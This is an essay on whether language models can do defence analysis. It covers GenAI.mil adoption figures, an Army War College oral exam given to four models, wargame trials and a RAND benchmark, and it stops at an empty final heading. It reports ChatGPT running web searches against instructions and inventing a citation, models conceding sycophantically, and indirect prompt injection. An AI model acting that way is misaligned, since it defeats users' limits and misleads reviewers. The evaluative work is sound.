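# Whether language models can produce military research, and what that means for the quality and control of defence analysis

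## Defence analysis and what a language model adds to it

Defence analysis is research meant to inform military decisions. It ranges from a two-page judgement on what a foreign navy will do next week to a two-year study of which aircraft to buy. Large language models (AI systems that learn from text and produce text in answer to a prompt; "models" from here on) came into this work in the early 2020s, mostly as experiments. In 2024, *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, still described military uses as exploratory. That no longer holds for the United States, whose defence department has since opened commercial models to its entire workforce. A model can now produce a document with the headings, tone and footnotes of a finished study in minutes, but those features don't show that any person or model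 has done the research behind it.

### Who writes it and who acts on it

Intelligence assessments are judgements about what an adversary has, is doing or intends. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency writes them, as do the intelligence staffs of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or manage a function such as transport). In Britain, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, writes most of them. Commanders and ministers act on these assessments, sometimes within hours and usually without seeing the raw reports they are based on. This is one reason the US has a directive, ICD 203, on how analysts should source and word assessments.

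Operations research is the use of mathematics, data and simulation to compare military options. In the classic case, scientists working with the RAF's Coastal Command during the Second World War worked out that aircrews were setting depth charges to explode too deep to hurt submarines near the surface. Today Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Defence Research and Development Canada and American institutes such as RAND do this work. The people who buy equipment and set the size of forces base their decisions on it. Some commands also have their own analysts, who have started building tools with AI. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports one official's account of tools built by specialists from the analysis centre at US Transportation Command. One tool gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds,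 a job that used to keep four to five people busy for hours, though nobody has independently confirmed the time saved.

In a wargame, players take sides in a fictional conflict and make decisions. Analysts then study the record of moves and discussion and report what it implies for real plans. War colleges, defence laboratories and think tanks run these games, and planners and senior commanders read the results. Each game is only one run of events, so an attacker's win doesn't by itself show that the attacker would win a real conflict. Interest in using language models for wargaming extends beyond the US. Puscas mentions a NATO hackathon in February 2024 that had a segment on wargaming, and Chinese studies on predicting how an adversary would behave in combat.

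Policy studies are about what a government should do, such as where to base troops or which arms-control terms to accept. They are written by civil servants and by think tanks such as the Royal United Services Institute in London. Ministers and legislators make the decision, normally over months, and outsiders often get a chance to object.

Mid-career officers also write papers and theses at staff colleges such as the US Army War College, the Canadian Forces College and Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. An examiner's immediate decision is what grade to give. No one deploys forces because of a thesis, but some of these papers enter doctrine, and the officers who write them go on to sign the other kinds of analysis.

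### The steps of a study, and the one a model does best

Whatever the kind, somebody has to frame a question, gather evidence, infer something from it, judge how confident to be, and write the result down. An invented example shows how far apart these steps can come. Suppose a commander asks how many air-defence batteries a port needs. (All the numbers are made up.)

The staff first frame the question, because "needs" could mean several things. Suppose they decide that the port must still work after one salvo of missiles, and that it can absorb up to four hits. They then gather evidence. The adversary can fire 40 missiles in a salvo. Each battery has 32 interceptors ready, its crew fires two at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target.

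A battery has 32 interceptors and fires two at each missile, so it can engage 16 missiles. The port therefore needs three batteries to engage all 40 missiles (40 ÷ 16 = 2.5). A missile gets through only if both interceptors miss, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. On average, 3.6 of the 40 missiles would hit, just under the limit of four.

The figure of 3.6 hits is an average. If the shots are independent, the chance of more than four hits is about 29%, even with every input correct. The staff should therefore report that three batteries will probably be enough, but that there is a 29% chance they won't be.

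Now take the sentence "Three batteries would give the port adequate protection against the most likely attack." A model can write that sentence, and ten competent pages around it, without any of the work above. The sentence can also stay exactly as it is while an earlier step fails:

- The question was wrong. The commander meant a month of attacks. After the first salvo the three batteries have 16 interceptors left, enough for eight more missiles.
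- The evidence was wrong. The true salvo is 60. The batteries run out after engaging 48 missiles, the other 12 arrive unopposed, and the port takes about 16 hits.
- A different piece of evidence was wrong. The kill probability came from a sales brochure and is really 0.5. Dividing 40 by 16 still gives three batteries, but now ten missiles get through on average.
- The inference was wrong. A decoy that fools one interceptor also fools the next, so multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 makes no sense. If the second shot adds nothing, expect 12 hits.

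The judgement of confidence can be missing in the same way. "We assess with moderate confidence" is a stock phrase in intelligence writing, and a model can reproduce it whether or not anyone has worked out the 29%.

Human analysts write smooth nonsense too. But ten pages used to take days to write, and a person who spent days on the port would probably have looked at the salvo figure. Good prose was therefore weak evidence that somebody had done the work, and it is hardly evidence at all when a model can write it. Puscas summarises a 2023 list of intelligence uses by Adam C and Richard Carter, which includes automated report writing, and adds that models arguably suit the early stages of a report better than the finished product. That caution seems sensible given the port example, although a wrong number can also enter the report in an early draft.

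### Three ways a model comes to write a report

The source of a model's errors depends on what material it has to work with. On GenAI.mil, the platform through which the US defence department gives its personnel access to commercial models, users can chat, upload files for the model to answer from, connect it to web search, or run "deep research", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The War Department (2025), as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, launched the platform on 9 December 2025 for service members, civilians and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the department's description of ChatGPT as a tool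 for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and policy, so its official purpose includes some defence analysis.

In the simplest arrangement, an analyst asks a question and the model answers from its training alone. During training, developers adjust the model on a huge body of text, most of it from the public internet, until it can compute how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers then tune the model on smaller, curated data and, as Puscas explains, on human annotators' rankings of its answers. The model doesn't look anything up when it answers this way. If an analyst asks for the adversary's salvo size, it produces the sort of number that usually appears in such sentences. That number may be right, belong to an older missile, or appear in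 no document. The training text normally contains no classified estimates and nothing written after training ended, and it covers some languages much more thinly than others.

Hallucination, which people first encountered here, is a statement or reference that a model produces as fact and that its sources do not support. Puscas uses the word slightly differently, for output that is wrong but plausible. The test of support is more useful for research, because a reviewer can check whether a source supports the figure of 40 missiles long before anyone learns how many the adversary has. By this definition, an unsupported claim that happens to be true is still a hallucination, while a faithful summary of a false document is not, though it may do as much damage. Footnotes offer no protection when a model works from training alone, because it generates them the same way as the rest of the text,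 so a reference can look correct but point to a source that doesn't exist.

A model's answers can also change from one day to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents would benefit from summarising. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot gave additional suggestions for no apparent reason. It ran on a model with training data up to October 2023, so this is weak evidence of how often current models do the same.

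The same two researchers, from Tampere University in Finland, got better results when they supplied the text. Copilot summarised a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the essential points as they changed the length and format. Short documents can go into the prompt whole. For a large collection, the usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes from those. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil. Puscas describes an American company's demonstration with 60,000 pages of open-source material, in which a model took seconds to answer questions about deterrence and the likely winner of a regional war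 in Asia. But an answer about a war that hasn't happened is very hard to check.

The port study can still go wrong when the model is given documents. Someone may upload last year's threat estimate, or the search may return the interceptor count for a different version of the battery. The model may join two unrelated passages, or fill a gap from its training without marking it. The War Department claimed at the launch of GenAI.mil that retrieval and Google Search "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucination, but gave no figures. Puscas agrees that retrieval mitigates the problem but says it can't entirely solve it. A commander would want to know how often the model still makes unsupported claims when it has been given documents.

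A deep research tool is a model that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for sources, processes the results, searches again and then writes a cited report. It may therefore find the newer salvo estimate that nobody uploaded. Using one also moves the choice of evidence from the analyst to the tool. A badly chosen first search can steer all the later ones. Five web pages that repeat one original claim may look like five separate confirmations. A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't contain the claim, which is harder to spot than a reference that leads nowhere.

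Open web search also lets outsiders influence the analysis. Puscas describes indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page or document so that the user won't notice them. An adversary who wants the port under-defended may not need hidden instructions, since a few credible-looking pages with a low salvo figure could be enough. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never* reports a related complaint from some service members, that GenAI.mil's default use of cached Google results could corrupt its output. The department had advertised this feature as a safeguard.

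### Provenance and automation bias

A reviewer needs provenance to find any of these errors. Provenance is the record of where each claim in a document came from and who or what processed it. The record for the 40 missiles figure would include the title, date and page of the estimate, and whether a person or a tool copied the number.

Conclusions are harder to trace to a source than numbers are. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* recounts a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment plans, then asks which units will probably run into trouble in the next 60 days. None of the documents contains the answer. Lee was concerned about secrecy, because the combined answer can be more sensitive than anything that went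 in. The case also matters for checking, because no footnote to a single document can support such an answer. The reviewer also needs to see how the system got from the data to the list of units.

Somebody still has to check the record, even when it is complete. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. In the port study, a reviewer might never open the source for the 0.7, or might remember a test with much worse results and still trust the tidy table. Formatting probably makes this worse, since readers associate the look of an official assessment with the checks that normally precede one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes a false report on a Chinese ship for which an analyst used AI both to interpret the intelligence and to put it into the standard format.

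### How many people use GenAI.mil

Tracing the platform's user numbers to their source is a useful small exercise. Reports in 2026 gave both 1.3 million and 1.5 million, and some presented the larger figure as daily users.

The 1.3 million figure comes from the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from about five months after the launch. It counts personnel who "have used the platform", including anyone who logged in once in December and never came back. The department had counted the same way earlier in the year in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, which reported more than one million "unique users" after two months.

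The 1.5 million figure comes from a remark by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, at the Hudson Institute in June. *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes him as saying that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) referred to "1.5 million daily users".

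The figure of 1.5 million daily users is hard to believe. On 23 June the CDAO put the number of people who had ever used the platform at over 1.6 million. If both counts were right, about 94% of everyone who had tried GenAI.mil was using it every day. In September Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). So the 1.5 million is almost certainly an update, some six weeks later, of the same running total as the 1.3 million. The department doesn't seem to have published a daily count for June that would settle it.

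The starting point of 80,000 has a similar problem. Michael dated it to December 2025, and Constantin took it to be the number of users when the platform launched. Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier, and described it as everyone in the department who was using generative AI, when the tools were still home-made. If he is right, the jump from 80,000 to 1.5 million compares two different things. A newer figure also conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million. Two days after he gave it, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher number to a top official. One figure might be a count of log-ins, or one might be out of date. Until the department explains, the most careful estimate available is that 1.7 million people have tried the platform and half a million use it regularly.

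Michael's training figures are also relevant to automation bias. He said in June that 50,000 people, about 3% of the users he claimed, had signed up for training on the tools, and that there was a waiting list.

All of these mistakes could have been made without a language model. But a deep research tool that searched for GenAI.mil's daily users in the summer of 2026 could have found the 1.5 million figure in several sources and cited each source correctly.

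### Four questions to ask of any such study

A reader should be able to trace each claim to evidence. For the port, this means finding the dated estimate cited for the 40 missiles and confirming that it contains that number.

A study can have perfect sourcing and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence, as the decoy study does. Checking citations won't reveal this. Someone has to redo the reasoning, and know enough about air defence to ask whether two interceptors can fail for the same reason.

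It should be possible to name a particular person who could have caught an error before anyone used the result, and who had the time, knowledge and access to sources to do so. The statement "a human reviewed it" doesn't show whether the reviewer had any of these. The time available varies widely with the kind of analysis. An examiner may have weeks to read a thesis, while an intelligence assessment may reach a commander the same afternoon. Pressure to work faster, which the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 increases, reduces review time first.

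The third question is who answers for the result. If the port takes 16 hits, an inquiry can call the officer who signed the study, the commander who accepted it, and perhaps the officials who approved the tool, but it can't discipline a model. The signature means little unless the officer can explain where the 40 came from and why three batteries seemed enough, which brings back the first two questions.

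## The Army War College examination of four models

The US Army War College gives senior officers an oral examination after they finish the core classes of its ten-month course. In February and March 2026, its faculty gave the same examination to four commercial models. All four passed, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026). The three, who all work at the college, call the exercise MilBench and offer it as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for strategic thinking. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), from an Army research centre, had already used the name MilBench for software that measures how much a model knows about the Army.

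A model that passes an examination in strategy may still be unable to think strategically, and colleagues at the same college have published evidence that models can't.

### How the examination works

Each student takes a 90-minute oral exam with a team of faculty members who haven't taught them. The team picks three questions from a list of twelve that the student has already seen. For each question, the student makes a few notes, speaks for five minutes, and then answers unscripted follow-up questions for ten minutes. Students can't use books, and their answers must draw on at least two courses and include historical or current examples. The team then grades integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. A student needs a B or better in each category to pass, and anyone who fails retakes the exam with a different team.

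Eight faculty volunteers formed three panels, and each panel examined OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.2. The panels talked to the models aloud and opened every session with the same prompt. They asked two or three questions from the college's list, followed up as they would with a student, and graded the answers with the rubric used for students. Sessions lasted between 15 minutes and an hour.

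Nobody gave the models the course readings or told them what the courses were. This was a limited handicap, because joint doctrine and the standard theories of deterrence and strategy are public, and the training text probably included a lot of them. But Claude's average of 4.00 for integration is odd, because the top description in that category requires "exceptional retention of curriculum content", and the models never received the curriculum. Either the curriculum overlaps heavily with public text, or the examiners gave credit for the right vocabulary.

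The follow-up questions are the best part of the design because an oral examiner can ask what a vague phrase means, whereas a written benchmark such as RAND's usually scores one answer to each question.

### Grades and mistakes

On the college's scale, an A+ is worth 4.33, an A 4.00, a B+ 3.33 and a B 3.00. Each grade below is for a single category, so one session produced several grades.

| Model | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Number of grades |
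|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 13 |

Claude usually began by setting out the stakeholders and constraints, then worked through them. With one panel, its first answers lasted nine or ten minutes. One examiner gave it an A+ in all three categories, while another would have preferred it to defend an opinion rather than show encyclopaedic knowledge. The other models mostly answered in 30 to 60 seconds. Examiners called ChatGPT "buzzwordy" and Grok "arrogant", and several compared Gemini to a tired student because its voice became garbled and its answers repetitive after 10 to 15 minutes.

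ChatGPT described the outdated Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current acquisition process. Gemini gave multidomain operations, the Army's concept, as the concept for the joint force, when the right answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. ChatGPT also fabricated a citation to the college's curriculum, which it had never received. In another session it ran several internet searches, although the instructions prohibited outside sources.

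Those searches are the most worrying of the four for anyone who wants to use a model on real work, because an analyst who tells a model to use only the approved documents relies on the same kind of instruction. The searches also mean at least one session wasn't closed-book, yet Boyce and colleagues count every round as a pass.

The faculty panels caught these mistakes because they teach the subject and know the name of the Joint Warfighting Concept without looking it up. They would have found it much harder to catch an invented figure for a foreign navy's missile stocks while listening, and a spoken answer has no footnotes to check afterwards.

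Boyce and colleagues also found that the models readily conceded when challenged. When an examiner told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational, it agreed at once. Claude, challenged on a planning error, replied "Of course. You're right." The researchers treat this as sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but an analyst who has made an error ought to concede it. A fair test would challenge both correct and wrong answers and count how often the model changes each kind. The pilot reports no such count. It also reports that ChatGPT was hard to move off an answer once it had settled on one. These findings can be consistent if a model agrees with the criticism and then carries on as before, which would be worse than openly refusing to change its answer.

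Some of the models' omissions would matter a great deal in an intelligence assessment. Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but avoided the word "China" until an examiner pressed it, and ChatGPT kept to historical examples until the panel told it to use current adversaries. All four models chose the Indo-Pacific when they could pick any regional command. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to the amount of public text about the region. That may be right, but plenty of students might make the same choice, because the college's own course leans towards East Asia and ends with a unit on China.

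### Whether all four passed

ChatGPT's lowest grade was 2.67, a B-. The rubric lists a B- as unsatisfactory, and students need at least a B in every category, so a student with that grade would fail one component.

Boyce and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that an individual category "may have failed at a B-" but that the combined grades ranged from B to A. So "all passed" means every model passed on its combined grade, which is an easier rule than the one for students. The possibility of a failed category is also hard to reconcile with their statement that no faculty member failed any of the models.

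ChatGPT would have failed one session and had to sit the examination again if its 2.67, a B-, was the panel's agreed grade. But examiners graded alone before deliberating and giving the model its result, so the 2.67 may have been one examiner's first grade, and the panel may then have agreed on a higher one. The number of grades published for each model, between 13 and 16, doesn't show which it was. Three panels each agreeing on one grade per category would have produced nine grades per model, and eight examiners each grading three categories would have produced 24.

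Small Wars Journal's *The US Army War College Tested Four AI Systems on Its Capstone* (2026) says in its headline that all four passed, but doesn't mention the B- in its summary.

### How solid the ranking is

To test the ranking, Boyce and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between the models' averages with the spread of grades within each model. They report F[3, 54] = 17.90, with a probability below 0.001 that gaps this large would arise by chance. The 54 is the number of grades minus the number of models, which implies 58 grades. An endnote also gives 58, but the numbers in the table add up to 57. The mismatch remains in the web version dated 28 August 2026, although that version omits a reference list, apparently from another article, that was printed at the end of the April version.

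The missing grade hardly affects the result. Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations gives an F of about 18.9 for 57 grades, and either value is far above the threshold for statistical significance. The test's assumption that the grades are independent is a much bigger problem. An examiner who likes an answer will tend to mark it up in all three categories, and everyone on a panel hears the same session, so one good session can give a model about five good grades.

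The 57 grades are therefore closer to three independent observations, one per panel, than to 57. Claude came top with all three panels. If the four models were equally good, the chance of the same model coming top with all three would be about 6% (4 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/16). This calculation ignores the size of Claude's lead, which was 0.60 points, so it understates the evidence for Claude. Claude probably did do best in these sessions, but the published probability overstates how certain that is.

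The examiners knew they were grading AI. They predicted grades between B+ and A-, and the actual grades were close to that. They may have predicted well, or their expectations may have influenced their marks. Examiners who often used language models rated the AI below average, while the one who used them only occasionally rated it above expectations. One examiner gave grades that averaged in the A range, but that examiner's answers in the survey afterwards implied below-average or failing grades.

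The people who designed the test also helped to run it. Nagl sat on a panel, and a photograph published by War Room (2026), the college's online magazine and podcast, shows Boyce and Wheaton helping to administer the examination. In one session Claude named Nagl among the important thinkers on counterinsurgency in Iraq. The answer is fair, since he has written a book on counterinsurgency, but it was also likely to please an examiner.

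Boyce and colleagues recommend that examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future. Researchers could then mix in transcripts from students, which would address a serious weakness in the pilot. Six of the eight examiners rated the AI as average or better compared with graduating students, but they made that comparison from memory.

It isn't certain which model received ChatGPT's grades. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the typed version, and that it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI didn't replace that model until July, as Willison reported in *Introducing GPT‑Live*. If the panels used the ordinary voice mode, the grades listed under ChatGPT 5.2 belong to a model from the period of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The old training data could also explain the out-of-date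 acquisition process.

Speech may have affected the other models too. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin et al., 2025) rewrote reasoning questions for speech to compare voice systems with text systems. It likens a text model's work to a draft it can revise and a voice model's to a live performance, but warns that the systems differ in too many other ways to blame the gap in performance between them on speech alone. Claude sometimes paused for so long that the faculty wondered whether it had heard the question, which would fit a system that composes text first and then reads it out. The ranking may therefore partly reflect differences between the voice products, and an officer who types a question into GenAI.mil could get a different, perhaps better, answer than the panels heard.

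### The evidence from the college's wargames

Blair Wilcox, an assistant professor at the college, has been testing Scale AI's Donovan system in wargames. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified game in May 2025. When players asked Donovan how long a movement would take, it guessed instead of calculating. It was also unreliable on geography, and it lost track of earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory. The funding covered licences but no further development, so the faults remained.

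They compare generative AI with the tank and the aircraft, which armies at first used too timidly while enthusiasts promised that they would win wars almost alone. Each found its proper role through experiment. Wilcox and Pfaff therefore want staff colleges to stress-test AI in wargames, so that the Army learns what it needs before it buys. For now they consider generative AI unsuited to improving senior leaders' thinking about strategy. (They do use it for smaller jobs. A note at the end says that Gemini wrote the article's abstract, with light editing.)

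A guessed movement time is the same kind of error as a guessed salvo size in the port study. It should be one of the easier errors to fix, by connecting the model to a calculator and a route planner, and Wilcox and Pfaff ask for something close to this. An oral examination in strategy is unlikely to reveal the error, because a candidate can answer well without calculating anything.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, make the stronger claim that generative AI can't reason abductively at all. Abduction usually means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Suppose the port fires two interceptors at each of ten missiles, and both interceptors miss five of the missiles. With the planned kill probability, that should happen about once in a thousand such attacks. Someone has to think of the possibility that the missiles carry decoys, which no report has mentioned,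 and then work out how to check. Wilcox and Metcalf instead define abduction as the ability to make inferences about problems that have no precedent.

The paper describes two exercises at which staff used Donovan. On 18 July 2025 a team planning for US Army Pacific asked it for a solution early in a game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed after 30 minutes, and even then one of them deferred to it, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is a good example of automation bias, made worse by the team's attachment to the first plan it saw.

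The evidence on abduction comes from the other exercise, on 1 July, in which Army strategists on their basic course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and nothing in Donovan's output pointed them to it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could only return what fitted earlier patterns, and that no amount of prompting would have changed this.

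Taiwan is a strange example of a problem without precedent, however. People have written an enormous amount about a possible Chinese attack on it, and a model trained on public text would have absorbed much of that. Donovan's failure to mention a relevant and familiar fact is a real weakness in a planning aid, but it is little evidence of how the model handles unprecedented problems. The students missed Taiwan as well, so the exercise can't show that people have an ability the model lacks. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential".

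Wilcox and Metcalf also argue, independently of the exercises, that a model trained on existing knowledge will by design hold back new recommendations in unforeseen circumstances, which are common in war. But officers learn from existing knowledge too, and a new plan is often a new combination of old ideas. Researchers would need to test whether training on past text prevents a model from producing such combinations, using cases where the evidence is incomplete, several explanations compete and the examiners already know the answer. Wilcox and Metcalf ran no such test. Donovan used GPT-4o in the July game, so even a properly demonstrated failure would have been a finding about a model from 2024.

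Boyce and colleagues say that MilBench supports these findings by a different method, and that oral questioning comes closer to testing abduction than fixed benchmarks do. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the examination tests abduction, Claude's average of 4.00 for strategic thinking counts against the claim that models can't do it, and if it doesn't, the results can't support that claim. The results do support the more modest claim that models leave out relevant things until somebody asks. The second method also isn't fully independent, since Metcalf was one of the MilBench examiners.

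Another Army college reported more encouraging results. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), novice planners at the Command and General Staff College completed more work and applied doctrine more deeply when they used AI in a November 2025 wargame. The journal's later summary adds that participants who used AI identified more risks and more ways the plan could branch, but still needed people to catch hallucinations and planning errors. A longer list of risks might well have included Taiwan, though planners might have overlooked it among the other entries.

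### Examinations as evidence of strategic thinking

Boyce and colleagues write that the examination shows whether someone has an adequate grasp of strategic frameworks. They don't claim that a pass proves good judgement, and they conclude that the models aren't ready for high-stakes roles in which leaders depend on them. They still have decent reasons for using the examination on models. The college already relies on it for senior officers, experienced examiners can probe an answer that merely sounds right, and general benchmarks provide little information about military work.

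A test that works for people can mislead when it is given to a model. An officer who can discuss deterrence for an hour has usually spent a couple of decades in uniform, seen plans go wrong and had to answer for some of them. The examiners don't need to test for that experience because every student arrives with it, but they can't assume a model has anything beyond what its answers show. Even for students, the examination counts for less than 10% of the final grade.

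The rubric's definition of strategic thinking includes "reflective judgment" and the ability to envision the future. After four models had passed, Boyce and colleagues said that the pilot had shown "intelligence" but that "wisdom", the ability to weigh values that don't compare and to use judgement rooted in experience, lay outside it. They may be right, but a good grade doesn't prove that a colonel is wise either. If judgement always means whatever the models haven't yet been asked to do, no result could count against the sceptics. They could avoid this by naming a task and a passing score before the next round.

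### The port question before a panel

If the examiners had asked how many air-defence batteries the port needs, they would already have framed the problem for the candidate, who could earn a good grade without finding out that the commander had a month of attacks in mind. A sharp examiner might raise this in a follow-up question, but no commander is present to say what he meant.

The examination forbids outside sources, so it doesn't test whether a candidate can gather evidence. A candidate would have to recall the figure of 40 missiles or leave it out, and could probably talk well about layered defence and allied support for five minutes without it. The rubric rewards well-chosen sources, but the examiners can't check during the session whether a source contains the claim attributed to it.

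The examination tests inference most seriously. An examiner with a background in air defence could ask why the second interceptor should work when the first has failed, and a candidate who had simply multiplied 0.3 by 0.3 would struggle to answer. Whether anyone asks depends on the examiners' expertise. The MilBench examiners came from international relations, military strategy, leadership, law and political science, and none of these fields guarantees a question about decoys. Still, two or three specialists listening for mistakes as they happened provided far more scrutiny than a busy staff gives a ten-page paper.

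The rubric gives its better communication grades to candidates who express complex ideas "clearly, concisely, and confidently". A candidate could earn one of these grades for saying that three batteries would be enough, without mentioning the 29% chance that they wouldn't be.

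## Tests of how well models read defence and policy documents

The War College examiners couldn't check whether a source contained what a model attributed to it. Researchers at RAND have built a benchmark that tests how well AI systems can make this kind of check. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems claims about published research reports and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. The systems chose the right answer 48% to 54% of the time.

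### How RAND built the benchmark

RAND's summary gives the method and the overall score. Most of the finer detail comes from *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an article credited to ChatGPT-5.5 in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. It is an awkward source because models did badly on the test it describes. The article matches RAND's summary on the overall scores, the use of AI to draft claims and the need for claims that span several documents. It is the only source for the other figures.

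According to the article, the benchmark has 240 claims from 14 RAND reports. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the claims. Many of the drafts were superficial or too easy, and 16 experts then revised, replaced and validated them. Abdurahaman and colleagues confirm that automated methods struggled to produce complex claims and that people had to intervene substantially.

The benchmark is probably easier than real work. Claims drafted by a model may well be ones that models find easy, even after an expert has edited them. Only 17 of the 240 claims count as hard, so a system could get all 17 wrong and still score 93%. Each claim also concerns a single report, whereas an analyst working out the size of an adversary's salvo has to compare several estimates that disagree. Some of the material isn't military, such as a claim about stress among teachers.

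The systems had to judge whether a source supported a claim, as a reviewer does when checking a footnote. They didn't write any claims themselves, so the scores don't show how often a model makes unsupported claims when it writes from documents.

### Six kinds of claim

Most benchmarks of this type label claims only as true or false. RAND uses six categories, and the port study shows why they matter. An invented test report on the port's interceptor contains three findings: the interceptor destroyed 14 of 20 targets; none of the targets carried decoys; and the test team considers the interceptor ready for service, but an outside reviewer quoted in the report disagrees. The table uses the category names in their ordinary sense.

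| Category | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The interceptor destroyed 14 of 20 targets. | The report gives both numbers. |
| True by inference | The interceptor missed 30% of its targets. | The reader has to calculate this. |
| Partly true | The interceptor destroyed 14 of 20 targets, half of which carried decoys. | The numbers are right, but no target carried a decoy. |
| Divergent positions | The interceptor is ready for service. | The test team and the reviewer disagree. |
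| Contradicted | The interceptor missed most of its targets. | It missed only six. |
| Unsupported | The interceptor destroys 70% of targets that carry decoys. | Nobody tested this. |

A true-or-false test would not distinguish the partly true claim from the unsupported one, but a reviewer has to handle them differently. The reviewer can correct the partly true claim from the report itself, by deleting the words about decoys. The report has no evidence for or against the unsupported claim, so the reviewer has to find another trial or tell the commander that there isn't one.

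Partly true claims are also easy to miss, because a reviewer who opens the report and finds "14 of 20" may stop reading there. One of RAND's systems missed one, according to the article. A claim about teachers said that several outcomes had all increased by a statistically significant amount, but the source didn't report "difficulty coping" as significant. The expert therefore labelled the claim partly true, while the system labelled it true. In a finished study, that claim would have had a working citation to the right report.

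### What a score of about half means

RAND tested three set-ups. Basic retrieval-augmented generation scored 48%. GraphRAG, which first turns the documents into a network of linked facts and then searches it, scored 54%. A long-context system, which gives the model much more of the text at once, scored 53%.

GraphRAG's lead over basic retrieval is about 14 claims out of 240. In a sample that small, chance alone could move each score by about six points in either direction, so the ranking isn't very reliable. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, still treat the choice between basic retrieval and more elaborate designs as an open question.

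A long-context system has more of the text in view than a retrieval system, so it should miss the right passage less often. If failed searches had caused most of the errors, the long-context system should have gained far more than five points. In many of the cases they got wrong, the models probably had the relevant passage but misjudged what it supported, although models can also overlook things in a long text.

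How bad a score of 48% is depends on what guessing would score. With six equally common categories, guessing would score about 17%, so all three systems clearly did better than chance. But Pascal's Chatbot Q&As mentions that o3's drafts fell unevenly across the categories, and neither the article nor RAND's summary gives the final mix. If 40% of the claims were explicitly true, a system that always gave that answer would score 40% without reading the reports, and the three systems' lead over it would be fairly small.

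The scores rose to between 75% and 80% when RAND reduced the six categories to two. Part of the rise comes from the easier question, since guessing between two equally common answers is right 50% of the time. If RAND counted the partly true claims as true, the mistake about the teachers became a correct answer, which would also have raised the scores.

Even 80% would be a poor rate for a checker. Suppose a staff uses such a system to check a study with 100 claims, ten of which the sources don't support, and the system is right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It catches eight of the ten unsupported claims but also flags 18 of the 90 supported ones, so an analyst has to work through 26 flags to find eight errors. The other two unsupported claims stay in the study marked as supported, and automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will check them again.

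Abdurahaman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that baseline systems might need changes and stress-testing before anyone can rely on them for high-stakes policy work. RAND's summary doesn't name the models inside the three systems, but they were probably dated by the time RAND published. The team recommends trying newer reasoning models, and OpenAI had released o3 a year earlier, in April 2025.

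### How often two people would agree

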